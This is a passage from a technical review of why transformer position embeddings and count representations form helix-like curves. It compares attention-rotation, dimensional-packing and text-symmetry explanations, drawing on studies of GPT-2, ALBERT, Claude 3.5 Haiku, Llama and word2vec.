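Figures from Kamoda and colleagues suggest the scale of realistic gains. In one first-layer head of GPT-2 small, the scores from comparing position vectors range from about −40 to 0 over most positions. GPT-2 divides these scores by 8 before the softmax, which leaves a range of about 5, and a cosine with that range has a gain of about 2.5. This head is not a previous-token head, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a gain of 27,000 is far larger.

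Slow turns alone therefore cannot single out the previous token, and neither can fast turns alone, because they repeat. If the period is 10 tokens, the tokens at distances k + 10, k + 20 and so on score exactly as high as the one at distance k, so in a text of 512 tokens, attention would be split among about fifty tokens.

Several circles together solve both problems. Take the four main frequencies of albert-base-v2 (1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over 512 positions), and suppose for simplicity that all four circles have radius 1 and that a head rotates each by the angle for its own frequency. The combined score is 4 at the target and 3.81 one position away, a difference of 0.19, of which the fastest circle supplies nine-tenths. A gain of about 10 is again enough. Beyond the immediate neighbours, the closest rival lies 104 positions from the target. It scores 0.80 lower and so receives less than a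 three-thousandth of the target's weight. The slowest circle supplies 0.71 of that 0.80, although it is useless for telling neighbours apart. (Tokens almost 512 positions from the target are an exception, since all four circles come round together there.)

These numbers limit how much the first explanation can account for the helix in GPT-2's plots. A helix with, say, four turns over 1,024 positions would need a gain of about 6,600 to separate neighbouring tokens. If heads find the previous token by rotation, they must use faster and smaller components, and a plot of the top three components leaves most of these out. The large slow loops could still support a broad preference for nearby text. With a gain of 2.5 and a period of 512, a cosine centred on the current token gives a token 128 positions back about a twelfth of the current token's weight.

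### Distance in the scores of trained models

The main evidence for this explanation comes from Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They computed the Gram matrix of the position vectors in BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA (another relative of BERT), and measured how close each one was to a Toeplitz matrix, which is constant along each diagonal. They used R², the share of the variation among the entries that the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix accounts for. R² is 1 when the inner products depend only on the distance between positions.

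Wennberg and Henter found diagonal bands in every model they examined. The bands were weakest in BERT and clearest in the newer, better-performing models. In the versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters, the last 128 position vectors showed no structure, and they suspect that these vectors are almost untrained. They also compared two releases of each ALBERT model size. The release with longer training had the higher R² and the better average score on five language tests. Structure that depends only on distance thus seems to grow with training. The evidence that this structure improves performance is weaker, because longer training can increase both without either causing the other.

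Since the matrices Q and K can destroy this symmetry, Wennberg and Henter also examined the attention scores. In the first layer of ALBERT-base, they replaced every token vector with the average over the vocabulary, so that only position could change the score. The resulting tables for the 12 heads were also close to Toeplitz. Some heads peaked at the previous or next token, some covered several tokens on either side, and others hardly varied with position.

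They then gave each head a trainable function of distance, a sum of up to five bell-shaped curves, and added its value to the attention score. In a 12-layer model, these functions use 2,160 parameters, compared with 65,536 in ALBERT's position table. The five-curve version, added to an ALBERT-base model that kept its position vectors, improved scores on seven of eight language tasks and raised the average across all eight by 0.4 points.

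The results were worse when the functions replaced the position vectors. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, ALBERT-base scored 83.8 with its position vectors and 78.8 without any position information. The distance functions raised the score to 81.6, recovering more than half of the loss. On the other six tasks, they recovered about a quarter of the loss or less. But ALBERT had gone through its main training with ordinary position vectors, and the researchers lacked the resources to train a model from scratch with distance functions alone. The shortfall may therefore come from switching to distance functions late rather than from a need for absolute position.

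In *Absolute position embedding learns sinusoid-like waves for attention based on relative position*, Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023) traced how some heads in RoBERTa come to concentrate on nearby tokens. RoBERTa's learned position vectors contain sine-like waves, which carry over into the queries and keys. The heads then shift the phase of these waves so that attention peaks at particular distances. A phase shift of ωk is the same operation as the rotation in the derivation above. These waves are compatible with Wang and Chen's finding that similarity between RoBERTa's position vectors is not periodic, because waves of many frequencies can add up to a single peak.

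Yamamoto and Matsuzaki left models with a causal mask for later work because those models behaved differently. Kamoda and colleagues analyzed one such model, GPT-2 small, from its weights alone. They split the first layer's attention scores into six terms, two of which involve only position. One compares the position vectors of the two tokens. The other comes from a trained constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. The inner product of this vector with the positional part of the key depends only on the attended token's position.

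In the two heads they discuss most, the comparison term is wavy and the constant-query term rises almost linearly with position. Under a causal mask, a score that rises with position favours the most recent tokens. When the two terms are added and passed through the softmax, the weight concentrates on nearby tokens and the wave almost disappears. GPT-2 therefore uses position in both a linear and a rotating way, and in these heads the linear part could produce much of the preference for nearby tokens without any circle. The axis of the helix may provide the steadily rising coordinate that the linear term needs.

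On real web text, one of the two heads behaved much as Kamoda and colleagues had predicted from the position terms. The other did not, because its attention depended more on particular tokens than on positions.

The blog post *positional kernels of attention heads* sorts all 12 first-layer heads of GPT-2 small by their positional preference, defined as the attention pattern a head would have if every position held the same token. Only heads 3, 4 and 7 concentrate on roughly the last five tokens, and their pattern moves along with the query position, as the first explanation predicts. In seven other heads the preference fades slowly over a long stretch of text, and in the last two it is nearly flat. The post finds many more local heads in the third and fourth layers. The slowly fading heads are the likeliest to use the slow turns that dominate GPT-2's position curve.

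### Farrell's two-layer model

Farrell's *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* matches the derivation most closely. It studies a model with only two attention layers and none of the other layers that transformers normally have. The model's 1,024 learned position vectors form a helix when plotted with PCA. The inner product of two vectors falls as the distance between their positions grows, and then oscillates. Farrell interprets this as a rotation from each position to the next, which would let one pair of query and key matrices work at every position.

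In a second post, *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell tested two first-layer heads by running the model on position vectors alone. For a query at position 8, the previous-token head's score was highest at position 7, followed by positions 8 and 6 with nearly equal scores. The derivation predicts this symmetry because a cosine centred on a distance of 1 has the same value at distances 0 and 2. A straight line could not produce it. The softmax then gave practically all of the weight to position 7.

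The other head peaked two tokens back, with a weight of about 0.59, compared with 0.28 for the previous token and about 0.10 for the token three back. Because the nearer neighbour gets more weight, a parabola through the logarithms of the three weights peaks at 1.8 tokens back. A rotation can produce such a value because its angle need not correspond to a whole number of tokens. A peak at exactly 2 combined with a linear preference for recent tokens would have the same effect. In either case, the two heads use the same set of position vectors to attend at different distances.

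Restoring the token vectors made both peaks flatter. The previous-token head then divided most of its attention between the previous token and the start marker at position 0, and the token on each side of the peak received about 0.07.

As in GPT-2, position 0 does not lie on the curve, and the mechanism fails there. The previous-token head at position 1 could not use the position vectors to find position 0. Farrell also tested how this affects an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Induction heads rely on a previous-token head to mark each token with the one before it. The model predicted the second token of a repeated pair with an average probability of 0.055 when the pair began at position 1, and the probability was 0.0000072 when it began at position 0.

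A head that depends on a regular curve should fail at a point off the curve, so the result fits the explanation but does not prove it. The model's training texts probably always began with a start marker, so an ordinary token at position 0 was unfamiliar in other ways too. Farrell also points out that the failure may come from what the heads pass on rather than from where they attend. Later experiments on GPT-2 provide a stronger test by altering the position vectors themselves.

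### Reading distance without a helix

A model can also measure distance along curves that have no rotational symmetry. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* gives a construction for any smooth curve that does not come close to crossing itself. Two attention heads copy the position vectors of two tokens into the same residual stream, one with its sign reversed, so the stream contains their difference. A short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so the component of this difference along the local direction of the curve is proportional to the number of positions between the tokens.

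That direction changes along the curve, so the construction also needs a set of reference points. Each point has a pair of neurons that activates only when the tokens are near that point and measures their difference along the local direction. The post presents this as a simplified version of something GPT-2 appears to do when it measures the distance between two copies of the same token. The method needs more neurons as the curve gets longer, whereas a rotation needs one matrix for all positions. It also measures distance only after attention has found both tokens, so it cannot replace the rotation in a previous-token head. Since the method does not require a helix, a model's ability to measure distances is not evidence that its position vectors form one.

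*Sparse attention 4* describes a much smaller previous-token head, with four positions and two-entry position vectors. Training moved the previous token's vector to one side along a single direction and the other three to the opposite side. The trained matrices gave more attention to pairs on opposite sides, which was enough to pick out the previous token. With so few positions, a head can learn the previous token's position once, as a fixed place. The argument for rotation depends on a head having to repeat the same step from hundreds of positions.

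## Second explanation: many positions packed into few dimensions

A model can use position only if it can tell positions apart. According to the second explanation, the position curve forms because the model stores hundreds of ordered positions in a few dimensions, keeping the vectors similar in length and neighbours close together. A straight line does not have enough room for this, so the sequence curls up.

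Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, counts the characters in a line of text. Haiku has to compute this count from the lengths of the tokens, whereas GPT-2 looks up its token-position vectors in a table. They nevertheless cite GPT-2's helix as one of the earliest known examples of the same shape.

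### Why a line runs out of room

The vectors inside a network are noisy, so neighbouring values need some minimum gap to be distinguishable. If that gap is 1 unit and the values lie on a straight line centred on the origin, 150 values need vectors up to 74.5 units long, and GPT-2's 1,024 positions need vectors up to 511.5 units long. With position vectors that long, token information would make up only a small part of the vector after layer normalisation.

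Normalisation also removes most of the benefit of the extra length, because it bends a line that misses the origin into an arc. Gurnee and colleagues point out that all the values must then fit within less than 180 degrees. The average gap between neighbours is therefore at most 1.2 degrees for 150 values and 0.18 degrees for 1,024 positions. The gaps are also uneven. If 150 evenly spaced values lie on a line that passes 1 unit from the origin and extends 10 units in each direction, neighbours in the middle are 7.7 degrees apart after normalisation, and neighbours at the ends are less than 0.08 degrees apart.

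A curve that turns in several planes uses the space better. The next table compares a line with one, two and three circles of equal radius. Each value has a point on every circle, and the points move around the circles at different speeds, as in the sinusoidal encoding.

| Arrangement of 150 values | Dimensions | Vector length for a gap of 1 | Angle between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1, or 2 if it misses the origin | up to 74.5 if centred | at most 1.2° on average |
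| One circle | 2 | 23.9 | 2.4° |
| Two circles, with 1 and 2 turns | 4 | 15.1 | 3.8° |
| Three circles, with 1, 2 and 3 turns | 6 | 11.1 | 5.2° |

Each added circle allows shorter vectors or wider gaps, but it takes up two more dimensions. At the other extreme, giving every value its own dimension would make the values easy to distinguish, but it would take 150 dimensions, and a small error in the count would produce a vector unrelated to the correct one. According to Gurnee and colleagues, models use something between these extremes, a one-dimensional curve that bends through a few dimensions. Such a curve, or a surface that serves the same purpose, is often called a representation manifold.

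Gibson has a separate argument for equal lengths, based on how token and position are mixed. He extends it to quantities a network might compute itself, such as the number of the current sentence or paragraph. If each quantity has its own perpendicular directions and a constant length, none of them changes how much the layer scales the token's vector. But equal lengths only place the vectors on a sphere, where they could follow many different paths.

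### How squeezing produces ringing

To explain the path, Gurnee and colleagues start from an ideal case. They arrange the values in a circle to avoid end points, and require each value's vector to be similar to those of its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. The table of similarities then has a narrow band along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In 150 dimensions, 150 vectors can match this table exactly.

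They then find the five-dimensional vectors whose similarities come closest to the ideal ones, measured by squared error. They use the same calculation that rebuilt the circle from its Gram matrix, but keep only the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

Since the table is constant along each diagonal and wraps around, its eigenvectors are waves that make a whole number of turns around the circle. The band is a sum of many such waves, which reinforce each other at the centre and cancel elsewhere. If the ideal similarity falls linearly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 15, the constant wave, which makes no turns, has an eigenvalue of 15. The sine and cosine with one turn each have an eigenvalue of 14.5, those with two turns 13.1, and those with three turns 11.1. The five largest eigenvalues therefore belong to the constant wave and the waves with one and two turns.

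Without the faster waves, the cancellation is incomplete. The simplest case treats the five remaining waves as equally strong. For two points separated by an angle t around the circle, the similarity is then

s(t) = 1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t

The 1 comes from the constant, and each sine-cosine pair adds one of the other terms. The factor of 2 gives each wave the same average square as the constant, since the square of a sine or cosine averages one half. Dividing by s(0) = 5 gives the cosine similarity.

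| Angle around the circle | s(t) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | 1 |
| 36° | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0 | 0 |
| 104° | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 1 | 0.2 |

The similarity falls to zero at 72 degrees, reaches a negative minimum near 104 degrees and is positive again on the far side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing. The unequal eigenvalues in the example above give almost the same result, with a minimum cosine similarity of −0.22 and a value of 0.17 at 180 degrees.

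Gurnee and colleagues describe such rippled curves as optimal. In this calculation, "optimal" means the best five-dimensional match to one chosen table under one measure of error. The width of the band and the number of dimensions are inputs to the calculation.

### Points on a sphere

The same pattern appears when points settle into an arrangement under simulated forces. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 numbered points on the surface of a six-dimensional sphere. Each point attracted the six points on either side of it in the numbering and repelled all the others. They again joined the ends of the series to make a loop. The points moved in small steps, with friction, and after each step the program put them back on the sphere.

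The points settled into a rippled curve, and the matrix of their similarities had two rings on either side of the diagonal. More dimensions or a narrower zone of attraction made the curve bend more and increased the ringing. Fewer dimensions or a wider zone did the opposite. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball. Earlier researchers had found similar curves in models' representations of colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century.

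The need for room can explain why a curve bends, but not why it turns regularly enough for a single rotation to slide the whole curve along itself. In the first explanation, an attention head needs a linear map that does this to look back a fixed distance. Gurnee and colleagues note that curves like those in the simulation generally have no such map. The curve from the five-wave calculation does have one. It rotates the one-turn plane by t and the two-turn plane by 2t to move every point forward by the angle t.

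### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues studied counting in a real model by removing the line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapping it again at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and determine whether the next word will fit. By the third line, it assigns high probability to line breaks in the right places.

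A linear formula recovers the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, which either a straight line or a curve that advances steadily in one direction could produce. The researchers averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The curve looked like a helix in the first three components and had a more complicated twist in the next three. The cosine similarities between the averages showed ringing.

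A sparse dictionary gave a second view of the same curve. The dictionary is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a long list of fixed directions, called features, using only a few of them for each token. Ten of the 10 million features in Haiku's dictionary responded smoothly to the character count. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

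At most counts, two of the ten features are active. As the count rises, one feature's weight falls and the next one's rises, so their sum moves gradually from the first direction to the second. Average vectors rebuilt from these features alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Dictionaries of other sizes divided the curve among their features in much the same way. Features for higher counts covered wider ranges, so the curve represents the count less precisely towards the end of a long line.

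The researchers also tested whether Haiku uses the curve by changing the vectors. Deleting the leading components of the averages in one early layer made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere.

A second test used text wrapped at 50 characters. The current line had 42 characters and the next word needed ten, so a line break was correct. In three early layers, at the last two tokens, the researchers subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

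Other measurements in Haiku support the predicted link between range, precision and curvature. The researchers considered only values below 40 for the number of characters remaining in a line, and two components captured 92 per cent of the variance. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity between counts became more sharply peaked and the rings grew stronger, as the simulation predicts for a narrower zone of attraction. Token lengths fit less well. They range only from 1 to 14 characters, but three components captured just 70 per cent of the variance.

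Haiku also uses the curve in the way the first explanation describes. Some attention heads compare the count at the current token with the line width, which Haiku stores at the previous line break. Before a head's Q and K matrices act, the best-matching vectors for the two quantities have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterwards the similarity is close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width, so the head responds shortly before the line is full. Gurnee and colleagues therefore say that the extra dimensions both keep values apart and allow rotation. Sines and cosines also describe the curve almost as well as possible, explaining at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of PCA components, so the curve is more regular than packing requires.

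### The same curve in other models

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave the model text containing random strings that all had the same length, between 5 and 49 characters. Three attention heads compared the current position in a string with the length of earlier strings. The keys for length and the queries for position lay on similar curves, which matched best where the position equalled the length.

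Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the character-count curve in four smaller models with public weights. One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, which Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, examined in more detail. Three components captured 96.8 per cent of the variance of the model's average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. Two of these components rotated, making one turn in about 155 characters, and the third rose almost steadily.

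All these percentages describe averages, and *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns that averages may lie close to a line or curve even when the individual tokens are widely scattered. When Todd and colleagues fitted an ideal helix to individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, it accounted for 69 per cent of the variance. GPT-2's position table needs no averaging because it holds exactly one vector for each position.

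### Training a model towards a helix

If a regular helix helps a model count, making its curve more regular should improve its line breaks. Todd and colleagues tested this by training a small set of extra weights in the first six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The training moved the average vector for each count towards its place on an ideal helix at layer 5 and reduced the scatter around it. It used text up to 150 characters wide and did not score the model's predictions.

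On new text with widths up to 300 characters, the average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on next-token prediction reduced it further, to 4.6. But ordinary training increased the helix's share of the variance only from 69 per cent to 73 per cent, compared with 93 per cent after training on the helix itself.

Todd and colleagues then copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model. The error fell only to 12.9 characters, whether the coordinates came from the model trained on the helix or from the one trained normally. Copying the whole layer-5 vector from the helix-trained model necessarily gave the full improvement, because the extra weights act only up to that layer. Most of the benefit must therefore come from changes outside the three dimensions of the helix.

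They also repeated the training with other targets:

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, as a number | 7.9 |
| Circle without the axis | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced straight line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |

The helix gave the lowest error, but a straight line achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement. Much of the gain therefore came from training the model to represent the count more accurately, whatever the shape. The straight-line training constrained only one direction and left the vectors free to curve in the others, so this result does not show that a line would be enough for the model.

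Deleting parts of the curve gave a similarly mixed result. When Todd and colleagues removed the top three PCA components at layer 5, the error at a width of 150 characters rose from 7.6 to 22.5. Removing the three directions they had used to define the ideal helix had little effect at widths up to 150 but increased the error for wider lines. The model clearly depends on the dimensions that contain its curve, but these experiments are much weaker evidence that it depends on the curve being a helix.

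### What packing predicts for position vectors

GPT-2's position vectors have nearly equal lengths and show ringing, two of the features that the packing account predicts. Arranging the 1,024 positions in four turns around a circle would also put neighbours 1.4 degrees apart, about eight times the maximum possible on a straight line after normalisation.

The comparison between the OpenAI and Stanford versions of GPT-2 also fits this explanation. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a curve with more dimensions available should bend more. The Stanford models have less of their variance in the top three components, and their curves have more turns. This is only a rough match, because nobody designed the two sets of models to test the prediction.

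The account explains less well why position should occupy so few dimensions. GPT-2 small has enough dimensions to keep all the positions apart even in its random starting table. The account must therefore also assume that neighbouring positions benefit from similar vectors and that using many dimensions for position has a disadvantage. That disadvantage could come from competition with word information. In NeoBERT, however, the position vectors spread widely when they shared dimensions with words and stayed compact when they had a space of their own, which is the opposite of what one would expect from such competition.

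The account also does not fix the number of turns, which depends on the number of dimensions and on how many neighbours should be similar. With a single band of similar neighbours, as in the ideal table, the slowest waves are the strongest, so four circles should make 1, 2, 3 and 4 turns. In albert-base-v2, the four strongest frequencies go up to 49 turns. If all the circles had the same radius, these frequencies would place neighbours about 18 degrees apart, compared with 1.9 for the slowest four. They therefore separate neighbouring positions much better, but producing them would require a different pattern of ideal similarities.

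The exact shape is uncertain too. GPT-2 small's curve lies mostly in three components, but the simulation in three dimensions produces a curve shaped like a baseball's seam instead of a helix. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the simulated curve is a closed loop and a text has two ends. PCA also subtracts the average vector, so three components can describe a curve on a sphere in four dimensions.

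Models without ringing are harder to interpret. In the simulation, which allowed three to eight dimensions, adding dimensions increased the ringing. But the ideal table, which needs 150 dimensions, has no ringing, so the ringing must disappear once there are enough dimensions. The OPT models without periodic similarity could therefore have spread their positions over many dimensions, or their training may never have encouraged the assumed pattern of similar neighbours. Similarity plots alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Counting the dimensions that the position vectors occupy would help, because a model that packs hundreds of positions into a few dimensions without ringing would contradict the packing explanation.

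## Third explanation: regularities in text that do not depend on absolute position

The attention and packing explanations both start from the network's requirements, but the curve could instead come from the training text. Words for ordered things, such as months, occur together at rates that depend on how far apart they are in the sequence. For example, "January" occurs near "February" about as often as "November" occurs near "December". According to the third explanation, a model of any architecture that learns its vectors from such statistics must arrange them along sines and cosines.

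Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved this for word vectors in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Applying the result to GPT-2's position table takes a further step, because a token position is not a word.

### Vectors from word counts

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector for each word, using only counts of which words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all pairs that consist of words i and j, and Pᵢ the share of word i on its own. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M records the departure from this:

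Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

A pair that occurs together twice as often as expected by chance has an entry of (2 − 1)/1.5, or 0.67. A pair at chance level has an entry of 0, and one that never occurs together has an entry of −2.

Some of the same researchers showed earlier that word2vec approximately learns vectors whose inner products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The best match comes from the same eigenvector calculation that rebuilt the circle from its Gram matrix, applied to M. If there are enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, this match is exact, and the Gram matrix of the twelve month vectors equals the part of M that covers the months.

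### Why the eigenvectors are waves

The central assumption is translation symmetry. For a family of ordered words, it means that

Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j)

where the function C, called the kernel, has the same value for a distance of m in either direction. The months form a cycle, so December and January are one step apart. Now multiply M by a wave, cos ωj, that makes a whole number of turns around the cycle. Writing m for j − i, entry i of the result is

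Σₘ C(m) cos ω(i + m) = cos ωi · Σₘ C(m) cos ωm − sin ωi · Σₘ C(m) sin ωm

The last sum is zero, because C is the same for m and −m while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a fixed number:

λ(ω) = Σₘ C(m) cos ωm

The wave is therefore an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ(ω). The same steps show that sin ωj is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs, and each pair places the words on a circle. The derivation requires only that C be a function of distance. The choice of kernel affects only the sizes of the circles, since the radius of each is proportional to the square root of λ(ω).

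### The circle of months and the arc of years

In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the kernel falls off roughly exponentially for both months and years. They rescaled each family to run from −1 to 1, so a full cycle has length 2, and used the kernel C(x) = e^(−|x|/σ). For months, they added up the contributions of repeated cycles, because "April" may occur near a mention of the January before it or the January after it. With many evenly spaced words, the circle that makes n turns then has a radius proportional to

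aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), with kₙ = πn

Taking σ = 1 makes the exponential fall by a factor of e over half a cycle. The first three amplitudes are then

a₁ = √(2/10.87) = 0.43

a₂ = √(2/40.48) = 0.22

a₃ = √(2/89.83) = 0.15

The slowest wave is the strongest, so a plot of the top two components is a circle. The third component comes from the wave with two turns and bends the circle up and down into a saddle, like the rim of a Pringles crisp. Researchers had already seen this shape in language models.

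Years do not form a cycle, so near either end of the range from 1700 to 2020, the sums above lack the terms on one side and the sine terms no longer cancel. Karkada and colleagues still solved the problem exactly for the exponential kernel. The coordinates remain sines and cosines and the amplitude formula stays the same, but the waves no longer make a whole number of turns, and each supplies one component instead of two. With σ = 1, for example, the slowest wave satisfies k = π − arctan k, which gives k = 2.03, or about two-thirds of a turn over the whole range.

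| Wave | Turns, months | Amplitude, months | Turns, years | Amplitude, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 1.56 | 0.28 |

All values are for σ = 1, and only the ratios within a column are meaningful. In the open-ended case, the top two components trace a horseshoe, and the later components add the ripples that Gurnee and colleagues describe.

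### Tests on word vectors and a language model

Karkada and colleagues learned vectors for the 25,000 most common words in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia text. The co-occurrence of two months depended closely on the interval between them. The entries on the main diagonal, which pair each month with itself, did not fit this pattern, but adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the wave-shaped eigenvectors unchanged. The month vectors formed a circle when plotted along directions chosen without "May", which the researchers left out because it is also a verb. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted arc, and plots of other pairs of components gave the predicted looping curves.

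The arc of years had kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that their years have different statistics from other years. The kinks are evidence for this explanation because they occur where the text breaks the symmetry.

The researchers then gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, short prompts containing months and years, and examined its residual stream. The months again formed a circle and the years an arc. Gemma processes a year digit by digit, so years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had more similar vectors than the theory predicts.

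The waves also explain why a linear formula can recover a date from its vector. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves improves the approximation. The same reasoning applies to Wang and Chen's linear formula, which recovered GPT-2's positions to within about one token.

In real data, M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which violates one of the theory's assumptions. The theory still gives the right frequencies and relative amplitudes, but it usually gets the overall scale wrong. The proofs cover only word embedding models, so the claim that the result holds for any architecture rests on the similar shapes in Gemma and other trained models.

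### The circle without month-month counts

Karkada and colleagues also set the entry of M for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. This removed the statistics that were supposed to produce the circle. They then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the removed counts.

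The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. To model this, suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

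Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K(tᵢ − tⱼ) is the average of g(t − tᵢ)g(t − tⱼ). Translation symmetry is now a consequence of the hidden variable, the time of year, and no longer a separate assumption. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for the months hardly affects them. The limit on dimensions is essential here, because it forces the vectors to follow the strongest patterns in M. With one dimension per word, they would have room to fit the zeros too.

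A smaller test supports this account. The researchers combined the twelve months with ten strongly seasonal words, again removed the month-month counts, and found that the circle returned. It did not return when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead. Items can therefore form a circle without occurring together if they share a hidden variable with enough other words. This means the explanation could extend to token positions, which do not occur in text.

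### Symmetries other than shifts

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the result from shifts to any group of rearrangements that leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged. The group determines which functions can serve as coordinates, and the text determines how large each one is. For the twelve shifts of the calendar, the functions are again sines and cosines. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the average co-occurrence at each interval accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among pairs of months. In the main plane, the median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees, compared with 30 on a perfect circle.

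Their new test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The group contains transposition, which moves every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. This symmetry accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in how often the chords occurred near each other. In the main plane, the predicted chord vectors matched the measured ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The chords were arranged in the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same arrangement, with a similarity of 0.91.

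The evidence from astronomy is weaker. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the vectors of 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter language model. The vectors followed spherical harmonics, the counterpart of waves on a sphere. To look for the same pattern in text, the researchers chose four of 24 astronomy books, partly because the co-occurrence counts in those books already correlated with the true angles between the objects. In the Wikipedia sample, the correlation was only 0.01. The researchers had no co-occurrence counts from Mistral's training text, so they tested whether the inner products of its vectors depended on the angle. The result is evidence of symmetry in the vectors but does not show that the text caused it.

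Wennberg and Henter found that the inner products of learned position vectors depend mostly on the distance between positions, but this does not show whether the pattern comes from text or from the way attention works.

### Distances along the curve

A theorem by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, needs a weaker assumption and gives a weaker conclusion. Suppose that a model represents each value of some quantity by a vector of length 1, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a decreasing function g of their squared distance d². The length of a small step between two vectors v and v′ then satisfies

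|v − v′|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

because g(0) = 1. Every small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the corresponding step in the quantity. Adding up the steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance between the values, even if the curve bends so much that distant values come close together in space. The theorem does not require the curve to consist of waves.

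Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small's vectors for the years of the twentieth century, which they isolated from the residual stream with a sparse dictionary. The years lay in almost perfect order along the curve, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the logarithmic scale after an evenly spaced one had failed to fit, so the close fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

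GPT-2 small's representations of years therefore lack the plain translation symmetry that Karkada and colleagues found in Wikipedia's counts, though they may have it on a stretched scale. A similar stretching could explain why the first hundred or so position vectors are further apart in the OpenAI models. One more token of context probably changes the prediction more at position 5 than at position 805, so early positions may differ more from one another in ways that matter for training.

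### Which statistic could shape position vectors

Applying the derivation to GPT-2's position table requires another table of statistics in place of M. Counting how often positions occur together, as one would for words, does not work because a full block of training text contains each of the 1,024 positions exactly once. Every pair of positions therefore occurs together equally often, and the counts contain no information about distance. Counting only pairs up to 16 tokens apart would make the result depend on distance, but random tokens would produce the same counts as English.

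Cirrincione derives position vectors themselves from the mix of words that occurs at each position. The vectors should reproduce the differences between these mixes, measured by the Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions and at most √2. If this distance depends only on how far apart the positions are, the corresponding Gram matrix is approximately constant along its diagonals and its eigenvectors are approximately waves. Cirrincione concludes that the sinusoidal encoding is close to the best possible one for such text.

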